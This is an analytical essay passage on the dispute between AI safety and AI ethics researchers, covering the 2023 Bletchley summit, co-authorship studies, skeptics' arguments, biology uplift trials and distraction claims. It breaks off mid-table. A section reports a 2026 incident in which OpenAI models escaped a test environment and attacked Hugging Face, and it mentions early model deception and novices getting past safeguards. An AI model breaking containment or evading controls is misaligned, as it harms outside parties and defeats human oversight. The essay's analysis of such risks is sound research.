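The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, became the best-known test of the claim about rights. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization.

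The signatories covered much of organized civil society. They included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European and international trade union confederations, and the human rights groups Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Access Now. Consumers International, which represents consumer organizations, also signed, as did Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, academics and members of the House of Lords.

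They told Sunak that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They considered it a closed event that focused too heavily on remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They listed harms people already suffered: being fired by an algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing methods. They also objected that a few large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

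Their main request was that the communities most exposed to harm should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They based this partly on rights and partly on the view that these communities would give policymakers "the full picture". They also thought that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They did not say how many seats they wanted or how the people filling them should be chosen.

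The guest list partly supports the signatories. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed organizations, has 46 entries under academia and civil society, including the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, attended on both days. In her speech to government leaders and company executives, which AI Now published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she warned that policy could further entrench the power of a handful of companies. The government did include some of its critics, so the signatories were right to write "selective" rather than claim that it had shut them all out.

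But the list includes no trade unions. It includes Scale AI, a company that sells data labeling, but no organization of data workers. At least nine of the 22 institutions on the title page of *Frontier AI Regulation* were also on the list, among them GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Many of the institutions behind the proposal therefore had a second chance to be heard, which the unions did not get. The overlap does not prove that the paper won anyone an invitation, because these institutions were already prominent.

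Matt Clifford, who helped lead the planning, said the guest list was short because the venue was small and the organizers wanted a focused meeting of about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil society groups beforehand, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The small venue justifies a short list, but it does little to justify leaving out every union while inviting Salesforce and Sony.

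In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the defense and security institute RUSI, Stephanie Hare argued that the official pre-summit events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry body techUK could not replace the expertise of unions, civil liberties groups, children's organizations and environmental groups.

A harder problem for the signatories is that no organization speaks for everyone AI affects. The TUC had 48 member unions with about 5.5 million members, nearly all of them in Britain, and it had no obvious mandate from the people in Kenya who labeled text for OpenAI. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), one supporter said that the signatories represented the interests of millions of people, but a group can represent people's interests without having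 been chosen by them. This is a reason to ask each group whom it speaks for, but it does not justify inviting none of them, since nobody affected by AI elected the companies or the policy institutes either.

### How the safety field formed its own experts

The history of the AI safety field helps explain who wrote these papers. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Much of this community came out of the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

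Ahmed and colleagues describe how a typical newcomer moves through these activities. A computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and uses the same forums to read papers about making language models safer. Others join universities and policy organizations, so the community's ideas reach governments from several directions. Money sped up the process, including large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put into such causes in 2022 through a fund at his exchange, FTX. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong after FTX collapsed.

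Ahmed and colleagues explain how people with similar training and assumptions could end up on both the company and the university side of a joint paper. Their study is less useful for judging whether those people's conclusions are wrong. They chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than fairness research. Fairness research also has its own conferences and habits, and most new fields set up their own venues.

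Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports some of the reasons for this insularity and its drawbacks. Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the biggest funders of AI safety, which makes its criticism more striking. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who co-wrote the paper with Bengio and colleagues, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed the AI safety community as "very fringe". So the safety researchers were partly outsiders when they built their own institutions. Publishing speed also mattered. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

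Many alignment researchers post their findings on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and its moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons colleagues gave him for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Talking mainly to colleagues is efficient, but it makes a group more likely to miss objections that only outsiders would think of.

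Three times in their footnotes, Anderljung and colleagues support their safety standards with a survey of 51 experts, 98 percent of whom agreed, for instance, that AI labs should assess risks before releasing a model. The survey is good evidence of what specialists think, but it cannot show whether a union or a patients' group would have put other measures first.

Press coverage of AI raises the same question of whose expertise counts. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and his posts drew enormous attention. Prospect magazine quoted Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender called for many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. Prospect added that journalists believe industry insiders too readily, whether the insiders are hopeful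 or terrified, and ignore critics or treat them as token skeptics. Its main example was a BBC interviewer who responded only with amazement when Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a colleague's estimate that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade.

Prospect gave examples but did not count interviews. Bender herself had spoken to the BBC that May, so the press does not ignore critics completely. But she has a point about insiders' expertise. Building a model teaches a researcher a lot about how it behaves, but much less about how courts, employers or welfare offices will use it.

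### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation that Ahmed and colleagues had described from one side. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They counted papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 9.5 percent with both as mixed.

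They sorted authors in the same way, by the terms in all their papers, and built a network linking people who had written a paper together. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 83.1 percent of its links join people in the same camp.

If researchers chose their collaborators without regard to camp, the figure would be about half, so 83.1 percent suggests a wide gap. The method somewhat exaggerates that gap, because people who write together get their labels partly from the same papers, which builds in some agreement. Also, Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors in this calculation, though these made up 51 percent of the network and are the people most likely to connect the two fields. The separate figures they give, 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, are consistent with 83.1 percent only if the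 count had two groups rather than three, so they must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller's other well-known result is that "just 5% of papers" account for more than 85 percent of the links between safety and ethics research. Their detailed results, however, refer to authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appeared in 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. To check whether this was unusual, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels and measured again.

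| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Links within one camp | 83.1% | About 50% if camp made no difference |
| Shortest chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% with shuffled labels |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% with shuffled labels |

With shuffled labels, 86.4 percent of the chains still ran through the top 5 percent. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people having a great many co-authors, and very little from the division between safety and ethics. The distance figures are also less dramatic than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism". Chains of five steps or fewer connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers but only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

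The study also offers little evidence about joint governance papers. Roytburg and Miller included no journal papers, and they excluded preprints to avoid counting papers twice and because preprints had not been peer reviewed. None of the five papers in this dispute is in their data. Their word lists would have been a poor fit for these papers anyway. "AI regulation" is on the ethics list, so the title of *Frontier AI Regulation* would have counted as a sign of ethics research. The broad view of AI safety in *What Is AI Safety?* also puts both camps in one field.

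Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that different categories could produce different numbers and that researchers may read one another's work without writing together. Their study is decent evidence that conference authors tend to collaborate within two clusters, but the joint papers' author lists are better evidence of who wrote those papers.

### What the public fears

Surveys only partly support critics who write as if the absent public would side with them. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, campaigners for an international AI treaty cited a nine-country poll commissioned by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. According to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, most people in every country surveyed shared experts' concerns about AI systems that people cannot control, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure,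 and the engineering of biological weapons. All three dangers are central to the joint papers. Concern about loss of control is the closest to a fear of extinction, although people can worry about an uncontrollable system without expecting it to kill everyone.

Anderljung and colleagues cited American polls in support of licensing. In January 2022, 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and in a later survey support was 70 percent. More recently, Otto reported for the news site CyberScoop that the organizers of a statement against the race to superintelligence had pointed to polls showing broad public skepticism about building it before strong safeguards exist.

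Campaigners chose most of these polls because the results supported their case. A poll on whether people worry about biological weapons also cannot show whether they worry more about losing their jobs, because respondents can say yes to both. Still, the signatories of the 2023 letter called existential risk "remote", while the nine-country poll suggests that much of the public worried about loss of control. Involving more people in the writing might therefore have added present harms to the agenda without removing catastrophic ones.

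National polls are a poor substitute for participation. A representative sample of adults contains very few data workers or people whom an algorithm has accused of fraud, and respondents can only answer the questions the pollster asks. Narrow participation may also be a political disadvantage. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community raised the alarm about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

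### Would other authors have written better papers?

On some questions, the missing participants probably do not weaken the papers. Biologists and people who test models are the right people to judge whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and adding a union official to the team would not change the result. The papers' technical claims should be judged on their evidence, and the absence of other participants is no reason to doubt them.

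The papers also make many non-technical judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that risk often depends on context, that regulators must track how a model's capabilities interact with "wider systems of institutions and incentives", and that weighing risks against benefits often requires the same knowledge of context. By their account, experts on models know only part of what a regulator needs to know. Unions, for example, know a good deal about protecting whistleblowers, which the paper recommends without much detail.

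The strongest evidence that these absences weaken the papers is that the papers don't discuss data workers. Even Brundage and colleagues left them out, which suggests that academics who study harm do not always make up for the absence of the people who suffer it. This evidence is only suggestive. Nobody has compared papers on the same subject written with and without such people, and the writers might have heard from data workers and still decided that labor conditions were outside their subject.

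One passage in *Frontier AI Regulation* makes that second explanation less convincing. In arguing for licenses at the development stage, Anderljung and colleagues mention that crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, often test models before the public can use them, as evidence that development and release overlap. They do not discuss what the testers would have to read or what protection they would need, which an organization of data workers would very likely have brought up.

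## Is the catastrophe these papers warn of speculative?

Adding data workers to the author lists might have broadened the papers, but it would not have settled whether the disasters they describe could really happen. Many critics call those disasters speculative, a word that can mean at least three things:

- the event has never happened;
- nobody can estimate how probable it is;
- nobody knows a plausible mechanism, meaning a series of steps that would lead to it.

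A danger can be speculative in some of these ways but not others. Two nuclear powers have never destroyed each other's cities, and experts disagree about how likely that is, but how it would happen is well understood. The lack of a precedent is a weak objection on its own, since regulators of reactors and aircraft spend much of their time on accidents that have not happened yet. Disagreement about likelihood and the lack of a known mechanism are more serious objections.

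The term "catastrophe" is just as vague. Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme risk" to include harms far less severe than extinction, but most of the skeptics focus on extinction. Evidence that AI could cause a very bad cyberattack therefore does little to show that it could kill everyone, but doubts about extinction are also little reason to dismiss the risk of such an attack.

### The skeptics' case

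Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), posted on their site AI Snake Oil. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in charge. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds, and adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, Epic's program for predicting sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

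Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, but they do not claim catastrophe is impossible. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, decline to put numbers on probabilities, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. A median forecast leaves room for the unlikely outcomes that worry safety researchers, since someone can expect a fairly ordinary decade and still think disaster has a 5 percent chance. Their evidence about slow adoption also comes largely from places like hospitals, which have good reasons to be careful. Criminals with a new hacking tool lack those reasons, and a company can test a model long before any hospital considers buying it.

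Two years earlier, in the Noema magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked what would have to happen before a superintelligent system could exterminate humanity. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three belong to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, so the debate does not simply divide companies from critics. The four argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI currently does none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and data centers, so a system that killed them would destroy its own support. To manage alone, it would need fully automated mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. Each step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

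These checkpoints are useful because they turn a vague fear into a list of developments to watch, but they protect people only if someone notices them and is willing to stop. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, suggested to CNN that robots able to build power plants, factories and more robots could take people past a point of no return without anyone realizing it. His comments appear in the version of CNN's story that Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

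Richards and colleagues also inferred that most AI researchers do not really believe in a serious risk of extinction, since they keep working in the field. This is the weakest part of the essay, because people may stay in a race for fear of who would win without them. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for dropping its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP in Prothom Alo.

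Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, objects to the kind of claims people make about extinction. She told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could in principle prove them wrong. According to a summary by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, she said in a WIRED article that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. But she also warned in that article that using current AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

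Khlaaf's objection is strongest against people who treat the mechanism as unimportant. Soares told CNN that the real worry is a system able to start from almost nothing and develop weapons better than ours. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told AFP that asking people how a superintelligence would kill them is like asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out. Russell is right that a danger can exist even if its potential victims cannot picture it. But no evidence could count against this argument, and it gives no reason to put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent rather than 0.01 percent.

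Published estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose figure was for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton said 10 to 20 percent, but also said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". The critics are therefore right that extinction is speculative in the second sense, and Hinton, one of the most famous people warning of it, agrees with them.

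Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first test went ahead three years later. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, but researchers can test the smaller claims on which a warning depends, such as whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory or stays inside its test environment. The joint papers of 2023 rely mainly on such claims.

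### What does a model add?

Critics also demand that anyone who calls a model dangerous measure its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is close to zero even if the instructions are dangerous.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this demand into a procedure. They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their group included Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson alongside employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They asked anyone who claims that such a model is dangerous to do six things:

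1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defenses that exist already;
4. give evidence of how much risk the models add;
5. consider how easily people could build new defenses;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. Applying the procedure themselves, they found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, a harm that was already occurring and had the best evidence in this comparison.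 Image models could produce pictures of a specific person, needed no skill and ran on a phone, and nobody could recall copies already in circulation.

The procedure's inventors acknowledged that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, and a footnote excludes scenarios in which AI takes over. Their low rating for software flaws also depended on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically as models improved. By 2026 Kapoor himself expected AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, according to Mediafax.

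Both sides accept the principle. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it "significantly increases the risk of harm" compared with what people could do without the model. So the two sides disagree about the evidence and about what to do while it is scarce.

There still isn't much evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* finds that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing tools. The choice of comparison also matters. While preparing to release its open model Beam, the developer Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, a model already in use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the trial small and its results not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A trial too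 small to detect a difference cannot rule one out. And if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk even as the total increase becomes large.

### Why act before the evidence is complete?

The main reply to the skeptics is that some harms leave no chance to learn from experience. Anderljung and colleagues wanted their rules to cover only models that could cause harms too serious to remedy adequately afterward. A court can order a company to compensate a job applicant its software wrongly rejected, but it cannot do anything comparable for the victims of a pandemic. Nor can a company take back a model's weights once it has published them.

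This is a good reason to act early, but it also applies to lesser harms. Compensation did not give the Dutch parents back the years they lost to false accusations of fraud. The extreme cases differ in their scale and in the possibility that the institutions that normally pay compensation would no longer function.

By the same reasoning, Anderljung and colleagues could propose rules in 2023 while conceding that no existing model had the capabilities they feared. They called estimating the probability and scale of the harm "exceedingly difficult and contentious" and listed how to balance acting early against waiting for information among their main uncertainties. A skeptic can fairly object that a prediction can never be refuted if it always concerns the next generation of models. Three years is long enough to begin checking the predictions, starting with those about biological weapons, cyberattacks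 and escape from human control.

### What the biology trials found

The best public evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a real laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to the models.

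The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did, as did five of the 76 without.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of those tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Neither difference in results was statistically significant, but the participants with models got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end of that range would mean that the models hindered people. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

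This result counts against the claim that chatbots had already made virus-building easy for beginners by mid-2025. It cannot show that they made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which makes a real attack harder than their test, and they warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models have improved since then. Skeptics of extreme risk can cite the result, although the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that takes such risk seriously.

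The results are very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90 percent of these novices said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could.

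*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists these trials beside earlier ones. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model.) Two studies from 2024 found no significant uplift. A later trial reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The two 2025 laboratory studies on the list had only eight and ten participants, so Hong's trial is by far the largest test of hands-on work.

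Together, these trials suggest that models help a lot with knowledge and planning but, so far, much less with physical work. They provide the least evidence about people with intermediate skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. A policy designed only around complete beginners could therefore miss more dangerous users.

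### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported for *Time* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. Observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long predicted.

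AI agents have now escaped a developer's controls and attacked an outside company, so the claim that they could do this is no longer speculative in the sense of having no precedent or known mechanism. The incident is weaker evidence about the agents' aims. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI had instructed the model to behave like an attacker, and the solutions to the test were stored at Hugging Face. A system that pursues its assigned task in a forbidden place is a real failure of control, but it is far from a system that resists shutdown to pursue its own aims, and further still from one that could overpower humanity.

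Critics saw the same events as a management problem. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, objected that words like "rogue" hide the decisions of the people who designed and supervised the test. They warned that investigating only the model's behavior could build the company's defense for it. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states were among those investigating. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, made the same complaint to Straight Arrow in July, suggesting that a company that says its model went rogue is avoiding admitting that it botched an experiment.

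This reading is persuasive about who was responsible. OpenAI chose the test, wrote the instructions and built the enclosure, and security experts thought the escape might not have happened without a flaw in that enclosure. But the reading does not make the danger more speculative. If ordinary carelessness is enough to let a capable system attack a stranger, people who worry about more capable systems can point to a simpler mechanism than before. The reading does change the remedy, because negligence calls for inspections, liability and penalties at least as much as for research on alignment. Bengio and colleagues had also asked for liability.

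On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. No other evidence from 2026 comes as close to the cyber capability that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. Their expectation that later models might cross such a line now looks reasonable, at least by a developer's standards. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and critics suspect that such warnings also serve as advertising. The designation describes what the model can do, while the amount of harm depends on who gets access and on whether defenders can use similar models to repair flaws first, which Anderljung and colleagues had thought possible.

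Bengio draws a stronger conclusion from the general trend. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition of the safety report he chairs, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could no longer be in total denial about them. He was referring to early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness. He is right that researchers can now study these experimentally, but we can't tell from early signs alone how often they lead to disaster.

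### Extinction remains a separate question

The trials and incidents do not measure the probability that AI will kill everyone, and assessments of current systems are mostly reassuring. The 2026 safety report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reported this finding along with RAND's caveat that the answer could change if armed forces built AI into nuclear decisions or if a model gained access to the command systems. According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, one MIT Technology Review contributor saw no realistic path to extinction from present AI, while another was more cautious.

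The dispute over future systems is mainly about the physical steps needed to cause a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, told CNN that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that such work fails if one ingredient or temperature is wrong, and that governments already control the supply chains for dangerous materials. About 95 percent of the novices in Hong's trial failed at the core tasks even with the models' help, which partly supports Xing's argument. The trial is weaker evidence against the risk from a system that deceives a skilled biologist, or one that teaches much better than the models of 2025.

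Xing added that imagining an unfathomable intelligence is fine in a debate, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. By that standard, rules on hacking have strong support, rules on biological misuse have partial support, and a rule that only the prospect of extinction could justify has very little. The 2023 plans do not depend on that prospect, because their licenses and tests would make sense even if the worst outcome were a pandemic that most people survived.

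### How an assumed probability changes the ranking

Some defenders accept that extinction or mass death is improbable and argue that its size makes up for that. The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A government can afford one of two programs:

- Program A corrects faulty hospital software and will certainly prevent 1,000 deaths.
- Program B improves the testing of advanced models. It removes one-hundredth of the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, so a 10 percent chance would fall to 9.9 percent.

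The expected number of deaths that Program B prevents is the chance of the catastrophe, multiplied by one-hundredth, multiplied by 10 million.

| Assumed chance of the catastrophe | Program A | Program B | Which prevents more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | B |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | A |

The programs are the same in every row of the table. Their ranking flips because of a number that Hinton calls a guess, and informed people's estimates of that number span a wider range than the table covers.

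If the catastrophe would cause human extinction, killing all 8.3 billion people alive, Program B comes out ahead whenever its chance is above roughly 1 in 83,000. Counting future generations lowers the threshold further. Richards and colleagues compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to favor preventing it, and evidence no longer matters. Richards and colleagues pointed out that governments do not reason this way about asteroids, spending little on the threat even though asteroids have caused mass extinction before.

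Critics have other reasons to reject the calculation. It counts only deaths, so it omits the harm to a family ruined by a false accusation. It treats the duty to stop injuring someone as a benefit that can be traded for others, although most people would not let a hospital keep using dangerous software because the money might do more good elsewhere. It also assumes Program B works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, in which case the figure for B might be negative.

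Defenders can fairly answer the complaint about guesswork by pointing out that a government that funds only Program A has also assumed that the chance of the catastrophe is below 1 percent. Leaving that number unstated does not make the assumption any better. Such a table is useful for finding out which assumption the decision depends on, but it is a poor way to prove that one group's concerns matter more than another's.

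### Catastrophe by accumulation

The example treats present harms and catastrophe as separate, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of *AI Safety for Everyone*, has questioned that separation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguished decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller harms that reinforce one another, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption. These harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

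On this account, discrimination and disinformation can make larger disasters worse, so they are more than smaller problems competing with extinction for funding. If an unfair benefits system destroys trust in government, fewer people may follow official advice in the next emergency. Richards and colleagues similarly ended their essay by suggesting that work on probable harms might also help prevent extinction, which they considered improbable.

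Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the takeover story. Researchers have documented many of the individual harms, so its first steps are not speculative in any of the three senses. The last step is speculative, because nobody has shown that such harms add up to an irreversible collapse, and societies have recovered from much injustice and disorder. Critics who accept the hypothesis should therefore provide the same kind of evidence they ask of safety researchers.

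Even a weak version would change the invented example. Suppose that correcting the hospital software, Program A, also preserved some public trust, and so reduced the chance of catastrophe by a tenth as much as Program B does. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, where the programs had tied, A would now prevent 1,100 expected deaths and B would prevent 1,000. At 10 percent, A would prevent 2,000, and B would still prevent far more, at 10,000.

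## Does attention to catastrophe reduce attention to present harms?

The government in the invented example could afford only one program, so money it spent on testing advanced models could not go to hospital software. Many critics think public debate about AI involves the same tradeoff. Their distraction argument is that attention to extreme risk takes attention, money or legislative time away from present harms.

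In June 2023, days after the extinction statement, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. The same month Deborah Raji, co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, said that the science-fiction story distracted people from problems they could start working on right away. In October Joy Buolamwini said she thought money and the attention of legislators were at stake.

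The concern that misguided fears about AI could divert resources predates ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo for this concern. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from pressing current issues.

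Some people inside the industry also wanted the focus on current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counts Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among them. This fits poorly with the version of the argument in which companies promote talk of extinction to escape scrutiny. A company that doesn't want rules on its most advanced models also has reason to say that the real problems lie elsewhere.

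### What would have to be true

Talk of catastrophe can crowd out present harms only if some resource is more or less fixed and the talk shifts part of it away from those harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues came closest to describing how this might happen in their Noema essay. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But finite attention is not enough, because the time a reader spends on extinction might otherwise have gone to sports news. Richards and colleagues were also worried mainly about attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not to biased software.

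Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considered whether the two fields compete for attention. If total attention is fixed, a gain for one is a loss for the other. But alarm about safety might also persuade people that the effects of AI matter in general, which would increase total attention, and ethics could then gain as well. Häggström concluded that only evidence could show which happens.

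The evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose, for example, that a newspaper prints 100 stories a month about the dangers of AI, and then a famous open letter warns of extinction.

| Situation | Stories on catastrophe | Stories on present harms |
|---|---|---|
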